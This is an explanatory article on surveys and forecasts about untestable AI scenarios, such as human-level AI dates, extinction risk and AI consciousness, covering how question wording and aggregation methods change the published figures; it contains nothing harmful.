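# Surveys of forecasters on untestable AI scenarios, and how question wording changes the answers

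## Why some questions about AI are put to forecasters

People who study the future of AI often want to know when machines will match people at all work, whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, or whether an AI system could be conscious, but no experiment can yet answer these questions. Research groups therefore collect informed guesses by asking AI researchers, people with strong forecasting records, online communities and the general public for a probability or a year, and then publish a summary of the replies. Policy reports and news articles cite these summaries, often as a single figure.

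A single figure from a survey can mislead readers even when it is quoted correctly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers and gives two dates for what looks like one event. It puts an even chance on machines being able to outdo people at every task by 2047, but an even chance on their being able to do so in every occupation only by 2116. Readers given only the earlier date would expect the change within a working life, while most of those given only the later one would not expect to live to see it.

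Writers can also easily misdescribe what a figure refers to. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey instructions were to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

### Probabilities, resolution and averages

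A subjective probability is a number between 0% and 100% that expresses how confident one person is that something will happen. Unlike a measured frequency, such as the failure rate of a light bulb, it can reasonably differ between two people who know the same facts. Someone who gives an event a 5% probability should consider $5 a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if the event happens. One outcome rarely proves such a number wrong, because events with a 5% chance happen about one time in twenty. Testing a forecaster's probabilities therefore takes many forecasts. Of all the events the forecaster gave a 70% chance, about 70 in 100 should happen.

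That test depends on resolution, which means deciding how a forecast question turned out by a rule fixed in advance. The forecasting site Metaculus compares the rule to a legal contract, because forecasters need a shared understanding of what they are predicting before they agree to be judged on it. Its staff suggest asking what score the United States will get in the Freedom in the World report for 2050, rather than when the country will collapse. They also distinguish forecasts from opinion polls. A question on whether oil will pass $140 a barrel by a certain month has a right answer, unlike a poll on how worried people are about the environment. Many questions about AI ask for a forecast and may well have a right answer, but nobody can look it up in time to tell the good forecasters from the bad.

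Survey reports also have to summarize many answers in one number. The median is the middle answer when they are ranked from lowest to highest, and the mean is their sum divided by how many there are. Suppose five people give the chance of some disaster as 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%. The median is 5% and the mean is 20%. If the most worried person's answer drops from 82% to 32%, the mean halves to 10% but the median stays at 5%. If the least worried person meant one in a million and wrote 1% only because no smaller number was available, correcting that answer would still leave the median unchanged and would barely move the mean. Real answers about AI are similarly lopsided. When 1,321 of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, their median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

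### Who asks and who answers

The survey with the two dates is part of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series run by the research group AI Impacts among researchers who have published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts has published results for 2016, 2022 and 2023, and its October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods lists a 2024 round with results still to come. For the 2023 round, the group wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offered them payment, and kept the invitation vague so that people already worried about AI would have no special reason to accept.

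From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 participants, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, whom researchers had selected for unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. They argued with one another for months, and the institute offered money for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy.

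In 2025 the same institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public in waves, with new questions each time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, which ran in May and June 2026 and dealt with catastrophes, cybercrime, authoritarian government and state restrictions on AI models.

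Anyone with an account can forecast on Metaculus and revise their forecasts as often as they like. The site publishes a community prediction, which is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. It scores each forecaster once a question resolves.

Open polls require the least of their respondents. Any reader can answer the polls on forums such as LessWrong, a discussion site where AI risk has long been a topic, so the results describe whoever chose to take part. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites people to take an open online survey. In the survey's 2025 edition, the median forecast for human-level machine intelligence was 2030.

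### What makes a scenario hard to test

The most obvious obstacle to testing a forecast is a distant date. XPT participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, when a forecaster who was thirty during the tournament would be 108. A long wait can also leave a question without a clear answer. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of a question that depends on a newspaper's reporting, where the newspaper closes before the question is settled.

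Organisers can instead ask about nearer events, but *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because questions that resolve soon often have a debatable connection to the distant outcome. The paper's example is a scenario in which AI causes major upheaval in white-collar work by 2040. It proposes tracking the scenario through a cluster of early warning signs, each closely linked to the upheaval but only loosely linked to the others, so that every sign adds information. Forecasts about these signs can be checked within a few years, though choosing the signs still requires judgement.

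Other questions rest on a premise that may never come true. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, and $70 billion if it was rapid. If progress turns out slow, nobody will learn whether $70 billion was a good forecast. Metaculus annuls such a question, closing it without scoring anyone.

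Then there are outcomes that would leave nobody to do the scoring. One question on Metaculus asks whether humans will be extinct five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can match people across a very wide range of tasks. In 2026 the community prediction, from 168 forecasters, stood at 1%. The site can only ever record a "no". A participant who cared about points and nothing else would therefore go as low as the site allows, whatever they really believed. (The question has a premise problem too, since AGI may not arrive.)

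Finally, even if everyone survives to the forecast date and the question's premise is met, people might still disagree about what happened. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and members of the public about whether AI systems could have subjective experience, meaning that there would be something it is like to be one. If a system in 2050 produced fluent, consistent descriptions of its own feelings, two observers could read the same text and agree on every detail of the system's design, but disagree about whether the feelings were real. More reporting would not settle this, because the observers disagree about what would count as evidence.

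### Framing effects, and questions that only look alike

When forecasts cannot be checked against outcomes, it matters a great deal whether the wording of the question influenced them. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording a question differently while still asking about the same thing. To detect one, researchers use a split-sample experiment, in which they give different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in expertise, optimism and everything else, so a difference in answers larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the wording.

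Changing a question's wording does not always change the answers. ESPAI asked how much more society should prioritise AI safety research, and in 2023 some respondents saw a definition of such research with one extra example, about reducing bias in AI models. Grace, Stewart and colleagues found no significant difference between the answers to the two versions and pooled all 1,329 (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, survey preprint, 2024).

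Without random assignment, a gap between two groups' answers is much harder to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience at Harvard University that answered an adapted version of the ESPAI extinction question. Before the event, the audience's median fell in the 40–60% band, compared with the 5% that AI researchers had given. This difference can't be attributed to wording alone, because the audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, they picked from bands whereas the researchers typed a number, the question had gained a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. Any of these could have moved the answers, and the comparison does not show by how much.

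Random assignment can show that the wording caused a gap in the answers, but not that the two questions meant the same thing. To determine that, one has to read both and check whether a sensible person could answer them differently without contradiction. "5%" and "1 in 20" are the same probability, so if one group answers higher because of the notation, that is a true framing effect. ESPAI also asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment from AI with no time limit, and others about the same outcome within the next 100 years. The mean was 16.2% without the limit and 14.4% with it. The lower figure for the shorter period is consistent, since a disaster might come later. A clearly higher figure would have been inconsistent, because a disaster within 100 years also counts when there is no time limit.

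Forecasts with similar labels can be about different milestones. Metaculus has one question on the first "weakly general" AI system and another on the first "general" one, and in 2026 the community predictions were September 2027 and November 2030, respectively. The AI Futures Project's survey and ESPAI both use the term high-level or human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but the AI Futures Project counts only cognitive tasks, while ESPAI counts every task, including physical ones such as wiring a house. Their medians of 2030 and 2047 therefore aren't directly comparable. The surveys also had different respondents and were conducted in different years.

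Cases are hard when readers cannot agree whether two questions match, as with ESPAI's pair of dates. Grace and colleagues call the gap between the dates a framing effect only "insofar as" the two questions refer to the same event, and they leave open how closely respondents connected the questions.

### The case for asking, and the case against

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, argues that forecasts are worth collecting even when the answers are sensitive to wording, because decision-makers rely on forecasts whether or not anyone writes them down. People at a legislative hearing on the dangers of AI already assume that the danger is large enough to matter, but they seldom say how large they think it is. In the XPT, the median expert put the chance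 of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Karger argues that both figures may be wrong, but that a reader can now say which is too high and why. He compares this to inflation, for which economists have tracked professional forecasters' expectations for decades.

AI Impacts makes a similar argument about policy. It also argues that the surveys disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. This second argument is more robust because it holds even if the researchers are poor forecasters, as long as the surveys accurately measure what they think.

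The first objection to asking forecasters is that a figure such as "six per cent" sounds like a measurement, when nobody has measured anything. Karger concedes that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the XPT, acknowledges limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented events. The ESPAI preprint gives two reasons to doubt its own respondents: their answers differ so widely that only a few can be close to the truth, and small changes of wording can change those answers a lot. It still concludes that everyone has to rely on educated guesses, which is a fair reason to consult them but does not make them any more accurate.

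A harsher version of the objection is that accuracy soon falls to the level of chance as forecasts reach further ahead, so the effort is wasted. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock answer that forecasters who see only one to five years ahead, and who revise quickly, could still help governments adjust policy in time. This is a good defence of asking about 2030, but a much weaker one of asking for a probability about 2100.

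Sarma and colleagues want governments to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether a group of forecasters puts the chance of extinction at 1% or 6%, since either is high enough to justify a plan. But the difference matters to an official who decides how much to spend by multiplying the probability by the number of lives at stake, because the 6% estimate gives an answer six times as large.

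## From individual answers to a published estimate

AI Impacts calculated 2047, ESPAI's best-known date for machines outdoing people at every task, from survey answers. Respondents gave years paired with probabilities. AI Impacts turned each person's pairs into a curve, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Other ways of combining the same answers give different results, and a different set of respondents might too.

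### Turning three answers into a curve

For each milestone, each respondent gave three pairs of a probability and a number of years. Some respondents estimated how many years it will take until the milestone has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible (the fixed-probabilities form). Others estimated the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years form). For HLMI, the longest period is 40 years instead of 50 because of an old mistake, which the organisers kept so that rounds would stay comparable. The fixed-years form tends to produce later dates, and the published figures combine answers from both forms.

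Grace and colleagues first cleaned the data. They dropped 555 of the 17,793 sets of answers because the probability fell as time passed, which is logically impossible, and 568 because they were incomplete. When someone typed "2033" instead of a number of years, they read it as ten. They entered "never" as 100,000,000 years.

Answers in the two forms don't line up, because one person has given a probability for 2043 and another a date for 90%. A curve for each person gets round this by supplying a probability for every year. AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, a common model for waiting times, in which the probability that the milestone arrives within t years is

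F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

Here Γ(k) is the same integral taken from zero to infinity, which makes the curve level off at 100%. k controls the curve's shape, and θ stretches or shrinks it along the time axis. When k is 1, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−t/θ), and when k is 2, it becomes 1 − (1 + t/θ)e^(−t/θ). For each person, the fitting program searches for the k and θ that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities.

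A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually misses a third. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis for AI Impacts of the 2023 data, Adamczewski (2024) describes a respondent who gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years. The fitted curve gave it 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to about one in 5,000. He estimates informally that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. He attributes this to minimising squared gaps, which treats a miss of five percentage points as equally serious at 50% and at 99%, although it changes the odds far more near 99%.

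### Averaging the curves

Suppose only two people took the survey. Ana gives a milestone a 10% chance of being reached within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 23. Ben gives 15, 100 and 330 years for the same probabilities. A gamma curve with k = 2 and θ = 6 comes within about one percentage point of all three of Ana's answers, and one with k = 1 and θ = 144 does the same for Ben's.

AI Impacts takes the mean of the curves at each year. After 21 years, Ana's curve is at 86% and Ben's is at 14%, so the mean is 50% and the headline estimate would be 21 years. The median of their two 50% dates, 10 and 100 years, is 55 years. By then Ana's curve has been close to 100% for decades and Ben's has reached 32%, so the mean of the curves is 66%. Both estimates are valid, because the first averages the probabilities and the second takes the middle of the dates people gave.

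With a third person, the median is the middle answer instead of an average of two. Suppose Chloe answers 13, 40 and 93 years (k = 2, θ = 24). The median date is now hers, 40 years, while the mean of the three curves reaches 50% after about 30. If Ben then changes all his answers to "never", the median stays at 40 and the mean moves to 41. The change has a bigger effect at the top of the curve. Ben's curve now stays at zero, so the mean can't rise above two-thirds and never reaches 80%, while the median reaches 80% after 72 years.

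Real respondents split in much the same way over full automation of labor (FAOL), ESPAI's name for the milestone about occupations. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of probabilities near zero and another near 100%. By 2500, most respondents' curves are close to 100%, but enough remain low that the mean is far below the median.

A third method is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds of n people together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. This method is useful because it responds to very small probabilities. The ordinary mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and changing the 1% to 0.1% only lowers it to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds drops from 3.2% to 1.0%. But a single answer of 0% pulls the result to zero, and many ESPAI respondents answered 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski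 couldn't use the method without first trimming the extremes. When he trimmed everything below 10% and above 90%, the result roughly matched the ordinary mean. He finds it strange to discard that much information from a survey that explicitly asks people about 10% and 90%.

### What the reanalysis changed

Adamczewski varied the family of curves, the method of averaging, whether to merge the questions about tasks and occupations, and whether to show how widely respondents differed. The table shows his preferred result beside the two that earlier analyses reported separately.

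| Question | Curve | Averaging | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI) | Gamma | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations (FAOL) | Gamma | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, with equal weight | Flexible | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His figure of 2110 for even odds on occupations differs slightly from the 2116 in the published paper.)

The choice of curve mattered least. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with "flexible" curves, a proprietary family of his own that always passes through all three points, and the combined result barely changed. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and the bad ones had little effect on the combined result.

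Changing from the mean to the median moves the early and late dates a lot but the 50% date very little. Under the median, the forecast reaches low probabilities later and high ones sooner, so it looks more certain. The effect is visible in the last column, where 2103 is earlier than both 2110 and 2843, even though merging two sets of answers can only produce a date between the two originals. Since the curves hardly matter, the median must be responsible. The end of Adamczewski's range therefore depends on using the median, but he rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". He says he chose it mainly for convenience, because it gives the same answer whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the years.

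Merging the answers about tasks and occupations moves the 50% date to 2073. More people had answered about tasks (1,714) than about occupations (774), so he resampled the occupation answers to give the two sets equal weight. He merged them because readers given two headline dates will pick one, and they seem to pick the same one. He looked at 20 works that cite the survey and found seven that reported at least one of the dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both that and the later date for occupations.

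One objection is that a merged date answers neither question if respondents understood tasks and occupations as different things. Adamczewski replies that the published figures already merge fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree. That is a fair point about consistency, but the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions plainly concern the same milestone, and it is disputed whether the questions about tasks and occupations do.

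He prefers to report the range from 2048 to 2103 because a single year doesn't show how unsure the respondents were. Full automation has an estimated 20% chance of becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, which leaves a 20% chance that it takes longer. His shortest suggested wording, that experts think it "most likely" to become feasible between those years, is easy to misread as ruling out earlier dates.

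The range is also a poor measure of how much the experts disagree. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Earlier ESPAI charts had a narrow 95% confidence band around the average curve, which showed only how precisely the survey had measured the average. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

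Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), separate two kinds of spread, experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and disagreement between experts. On most LEAP questions, each expert gives a middle estimate, a low one they consider 75% likely to be exceeded, and a high one they consider 25% likely to be exceeded. For the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median expert's middle estimate was 18% and the low one 9%. Across all such questions, experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts accounted for 49% of the total variation, and disagreement between them accounted for 51%. A median alone would hide how widely experts disagree on some questions. Asked what share of sales from newly approved drugs in 2040 will come from drugs discovered with AI, the top quarter of experts expected more than half and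 the bottom quarter less than a tenth.

Methods can also change between rounds. The 2022 ESPAI survey originally reported an even chance of HLMI by 2059, and small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved the date to 2060. AI Impacts plans to use Adamczewski's code for future rounds, so anyone comparing a new date with 2047 will need to check that the same method produced both.

### A forum poll and a running forecast

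*AGI Predictions*, posted on LessWrong in November 2020, presented more than a dozen questions, each with a clickable probability scale in the page, and involved no curve fitting. Readers answered by clicking on a probability. They could change the answer later by clicking elsewhere on the scale, or remove it by clicking the same point again.

The post defined AGI as a single system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Some questions were about danger, such as whether AGI will cause an existential catastrophe, and whether it will do so if the existing community of AI alignment researchers stops work. Others were about politics and economics, and asked whether there will be an arms race, whether one project will gain enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and whether more than half of AGI researchers will agree with safety concerns by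 2030. The technology questions included how many more insights on the level of deep learning AGI will need, with the options none, one to three, and more than three. The post reminded readers that their probabilities for these three options should total no more than 100%.

The scales came from Elicit, an online forecasting tool that also let readers write their own questions and paste them into the discussion. The display grouped answers into ranges of probability, and selecting a range showed the names of the people in it. Readers therefore saw a distribution instead of a single average. For instance, they could see that the three highest answers on existential catastrophe at one point were 85%, 80% and 76%, and who had given them.

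Because the poll was open while people discussed it, its faults came out in public. One question asked about the doubling of world GDP *growth*, when the author had meant GDP. As people had already answered, the author left the faulty version up and added a corrected one. A commenter realised he had answered far too high because he took "catastrophic" to mean hundreds of thousands of deaths, whereas the question only required danger to several people. Another noticed that four of the questions were tied together by arithmetic. If A is an existential catastrophe from AGI and B is a gradual economic take-off, then

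P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B)

so three of a person's answers fix the fourth. His own three implied 47.6%, while his intuition had said 41%. He decided to enter the calculated figure. A reply pointed out that the fourth answer was only the odd one out because it came last, and that he should reconsider all four.

A forum poll still shows old votes from readers who never returned alongside new ones, whereas the Metaculus median gives more weight to recent forecasts. If ten people said 20% last year and four said 60% this week, the ordinary median would be 20%. But if each new forecast counted as much as three old ones, the new ones would outweigh the old by twelve to ten and the median would be 60%. (The site's actual weights differ from these.) This weighting lets the published figure follow events between surveys. Grace and colleagues note that the site's median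 date for general AI moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, while ESPAI's published date stayed at 2047. However, a burst of activity from a few forecasters can also move the figure, even if nobody else has changed their mind.

### Who the figures count

AI Impacts collected roughly 20,000 email addresses for the 2023 round of ESPAI, of which 18,459 worked. It received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%, which is within the usual range for large expert surveys. In a pilot, the organisers offered $50 to one group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone.

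A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who respond think differently from those who don't. To look for differences, Grace and colleagues compared public records on random samples of 369 responders and 589 non-responders. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among responders as among non-responders, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

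Most of these traits had no significant relationship with the forecasts, but region did. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so a fuller response from Asia would probably have made the estimated date slightly earlier. The team also checked whether the survey had mostly attracted people already interested in the subject. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Interest was associated with higher estimates of danger. On the extinction questions, the median was 9% among people who had thought a lot or a great deal about the matter and 5% among those who had thought little.

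The team found no evidence of strong participation bias. The tests support this for traits in public records, but they can't measure what the 85% who didn't take part believe. Two people with the same job, region and citation count may differ in whether they find questions about the far future worth answering.

LEAP's organisers chose their panel of 339 experts by asking whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult. They recruited highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential people in policy organisations. Panelists spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, compared with an estimated 16 minutes for ESPAI, and wrote explanations of their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the groups, and these were rarely statistically significant, so the mix of professions probably matters little. But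 a panel like this represents prominent experts who were willing to forecast regularly, so it is a poor guide to what the average AI researcher thinks.

The LessWrong poll was open to any user, and it has no response rate because nobody knows how many readers saw the questions without answering. Its answers are mainly useful for learning what particular respondents thought, since their names are attached.

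### Why averaging needs independent errors

Averaging many forecasts helps because some people guess too high and others too low, and their errors cancel. Averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. If ten people read a thermometer that is off by two degrees, their readings will agree closely, but the average will still be off by two degrees.

The effect can be calculated. Suppose each of n forecasters is right on average but has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two of them have correlation ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always move together). The variance of the group's average is then

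σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Only the second term shrinks as the group grows. The group is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. With a correlation ρ of just 0.1, the 1,714 people who answered ESPAI's question about tasks would be equivalent to about ten. A large sample can therefore produce a very precise average that is still far from the truth. Nobody can measure the real correlation until the outcome is known.

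ESPAI respondents answered through private links, but their invitations also linked to the results of earlier rounds, and they had presumably read many of the same papers and news stories. The influence was more direct on LessWrong, where readers could see other people's answers before giving their own. One commenter suggested hiding the answers until after the vote, and another mentioned trying not to be swayed by them too much.

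Forecasters who consult AI models may add a new source of shared error. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus whose answers were already known. He calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the forecast. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, or 0.78 after he removed 154 questions that the models had probably seen answered in their training data. By the formula above, consulting all three models is equivalent to consulting about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro's figure is 1.3).

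Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but he takes those figures from earlier research rather than measuring them on the same questions. This matters because the yes-or-no format itself makes forecasters' errors partly overlap. Two people who independently answer 50% to every question, for example, will always be wrong by the same amount in the same direction. The models' errors clearly overlap a great deal, but we don't know how much more they overlap than people's errors would on these questions.

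Spiro then looked for signs that the models had influenced people. For 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus community's last forecast before that month with its first from February 2023 onwards. The community had moved somewhat towards the forecasts that the models later gave, but it had also moved towards what happened, as a well-informed crowd should. After he allowed for this, his best estimate was that the crowd moved an extra 0.2 percentage points towards the models' forecast for every ten points between that forecast and the crowd's old one, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero.

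This is weak evidence that people were unaffected. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Spiro calculates that a good chance would require about 500 such questions. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had less reason than most people to copy the models. The comparison ends in early 2023, only months after ChatGPT's release, when far fewer forecasters could have been in the habit of asking a model first.

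## How wording moves the date experts give for human-level AI

A question's wording can push everyone's answers in the same direction, and averaging the answers won't remove that error. ESPAI has therefore asked about dates in more than one way since 2016. In 2023, respondents asked for the probability of HLMI by given years expected to wait twice as long for it as those asked for the years matching given probabilities. Respondents asked about occupations expected to wait almost four times as long as those asked about tasks.

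### Two ways to read one curve

A rising curve F(t) can represent a person's uncertainty about when HLMI will become feasible, where F(t) is the probability they assign to this happening within t years. Surveys can ask about the same curve in two ways. A fixed-years question supplies t and asks for F(t), while a fixed-probabilities question supplies a probability p and asks for the t at which F(t) = p.

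Suppose Dana's beliefs follow the curve F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/20). On the fixed-years form, she would give HLMI a 29% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 75% within 40. On the fixed-probabilities form, she would say 3 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 66 years for 90%. All six answers lie on the same curve, so they are consistent even though the two sets look quite different. She would contradict herself if she said 20 years for a 50% chance on one form but gave only a 30% chance within 20 years on the other.

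ESPAI cannot reveal such a contradiction in any one person's answers, because each respondent sees only one form throughout. But respondents are assigned to a form at random, so the two groups' average curves should be nearly the same. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the average curve reached 50% after 34 years on the fixed-years form but after only 17 years on the fixed-probabilities form. If AI Impacts had used only the fixed-years form, its headline date would have been about 2057 instead of 2047, and with only the fixed-probabilities form it would have been about 2040.

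That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the published date between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The shift between rounds still seems real, because both rounds used both forms. Among people who answered the fixed-probabilities form, Grace and colleagues found a change that was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = .0001). Even the 34 years from the fixed-years group was shorter than the 37 years from both forms combined in 2022.

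The effect also appeared in the 2016 survey, and on questions about more than HLMI. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) call the two forms "logically equivalent" but report that they produced different answers to every prediction question, and in pilot studies. Earlier forecasting research had documented the difference without establishing which form is more accurate, so the team averaged the two.

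*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found a similar gap in a separate survey from late 2019, using forecasts from 296 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The fixed-probabilities form led to waiting times 57% shorter than the fixed-years form, so a respondent who would say 40 years on the fixed-years form would be predicted to say about 17 on the other. In a model that included respondents' backgrounds and the features of the survey, the form of the question was the only significant predictor of the expected wait.

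This complicates comparisons with older polls. Zhang and colleagues observe that most earlier surveys put human-level AI between 2035 and 2050, while most since 2016 have put it between 2040 and 2070. According to Grace and colleagues, the surveys shortly before theirs used the fixed-probabilities form. Part of the apparent shift may therefore come from adding a form that produces later dates, rather than from researchers changing their minds.

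### Why the form might matter

Simple anchoring, in which an estimate drifts towards a number that someone has just seen, doesn't explain the result. The fixed-years form for HLMI mentions 10, 20 and 40 years, and a respondent with no firm view might take these as a hint about the sensible range. The group that saw this list reached 50% at an average of 34 years. Forecasts centred on the list would have reached it at around 20 years, close to the 17 years that people gave without seeing any list.

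Anchoring on one's own first answer would explain the gap better. When asked for probabilities, a respondent who starts with a low one for ten years and adjusts it too little for 20 and 40 will make HLMI look distant. When asked for years, a respondent who starts with a small number for a 10% chance and adds too few for 50% and 90% will make it look close. Surveyors could test this by reversing the order of the questions for half the respondents, which should shrink or reverse the gap. The published comparisons vary the form of the questions but not their order.

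Differences between surveys offer only a poor substitute for such a test. The list that Zhang and colleagues showed to newly contacted researchers ended at 50 years instead of 40, and the gap between forms was 57%, compared with 50% in ESPAI's 2023 round. A later final year going with a wider gap is what one would expect if the final year pulled answers towards it. But the surveys also used different definitions, respondents and statistics, so seven percentage points prove very little. (It isn't even certain what people saw in 2016. Grace and colleagues give the years as 10, 25 and 50, while Zhang and colleagues give them as 10, 20 and 40.)

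People who suspect that HLMI will never arrive may also contribute to the difference between the two forms' results. On the fixed-years form, they can easily express that view by entering low probabilities for all three years. On the fixed-probabilities form, they have to estimate when the chance will reach 90%, which presumes that it eventually will. ESPAI respondents could answer "never", but some doubters may have entered a date anyway. If so, the average curve for that form would rise too steeply.

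Curve fitting is a less likely explanation. Respondents state the 50% date directly on the fixed-probabilities form, but on the fixed-years form it usually has to come from the fitted curve. A badly chosen family of curves could therefore shift one group's dates more than the other's. However, ESPAI's combined result barely changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with his own, so the fitting alone is unlikely to have doubled a waiting time.

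### Dates for AI with subjective experience

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* used both forms for a question that no agreed test can settle. Its May 2024 survey asked 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 825 American adults when an AI system with subjective experience would exist. The median answers were as follows.

| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system already exists (2024) | 1% | 5% |
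| Chance that one exists by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance that one exists by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year by which the chance reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year by which it reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year by which it reaches 90% | 2100 | 2075 |

The two forms of the question gave conflicting answers for later dates. Members of the public who were given fixed dates put the chance at 60% by 2100, while those given fixed probabilities expected it to reach 90% by 2075. The researchers' answers for 2100 were 70% on one form and 90% on the other.

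Answers to a separate question suggest why. The median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI systems will never have subjective experience, and the median researcher gave 10%. For someone who puts 25% on "never", the chance can't rise above 75%, so there is no year in which it reaches 90%. The fixed-probabilities form still required a year and had no "never" option. At least half of the public sample therefore had no correct answer to give to the 90% question. The paper warns that the missing option may have made these dates too early and less reliable.

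After fitting a curve to each person's answers, the researchers found no significant difference between the forms in the year when the probability reached 50% (p = .882). ESPAI and Zhang and colleagues did find a difference, so the effect may depend on the subject or on the years offered. But the test is fairly weak, because the fixed dates jump from 2034 to 2100. Many respondents would have passed 50% between those dates, where the year comes from the fitted curve rather than from the respondent. The test also seems to pool researchers with the public, which could hide an effect confined to one group.

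Researchers and the public didn't differ significantly in their fitted dates either (p = .383), although the public was significantly more inclined to think AI would never be conscious. The two groups may have reached similar dates from different ideas about the mind. Most of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books, but there was no ability that a majority of researchers thought required it. A member of the public might expect conscious AI in 2050 because they expect AI judges by then, while a researcher who also expects AI judges by then would need another reason to expect conscious AI.

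Neither group was very certain of its forecasts, with average confidence close to 50% on a scale where 100% meant complete confidence. The median respondent in each group gave only a 60% chance that people could tell if an AI system had subjective experience. The paper notes that a description emphasising pleasure and pain might make people more sceptical, and that respondents who had thought little about the subject beforehand might answer differently another time. Only 6.2% of the researchers who received an invitation took part. The paper treats the forecasts as more useful for understanding present attitudes than for predicting technology, which seems right.

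### Every task and every occupation

ESPAI's other comparison, between HLMI and full automation of labor, produces a much wider gap. HLMI arrives when machines working without human help can do "every task" to a higher standard than people and at a lower cost. Full automation of labor arrives when, for every occupation, people could build machines that "carry out the task better and more cheaply" than the people now employed in it. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude aspects of work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury.

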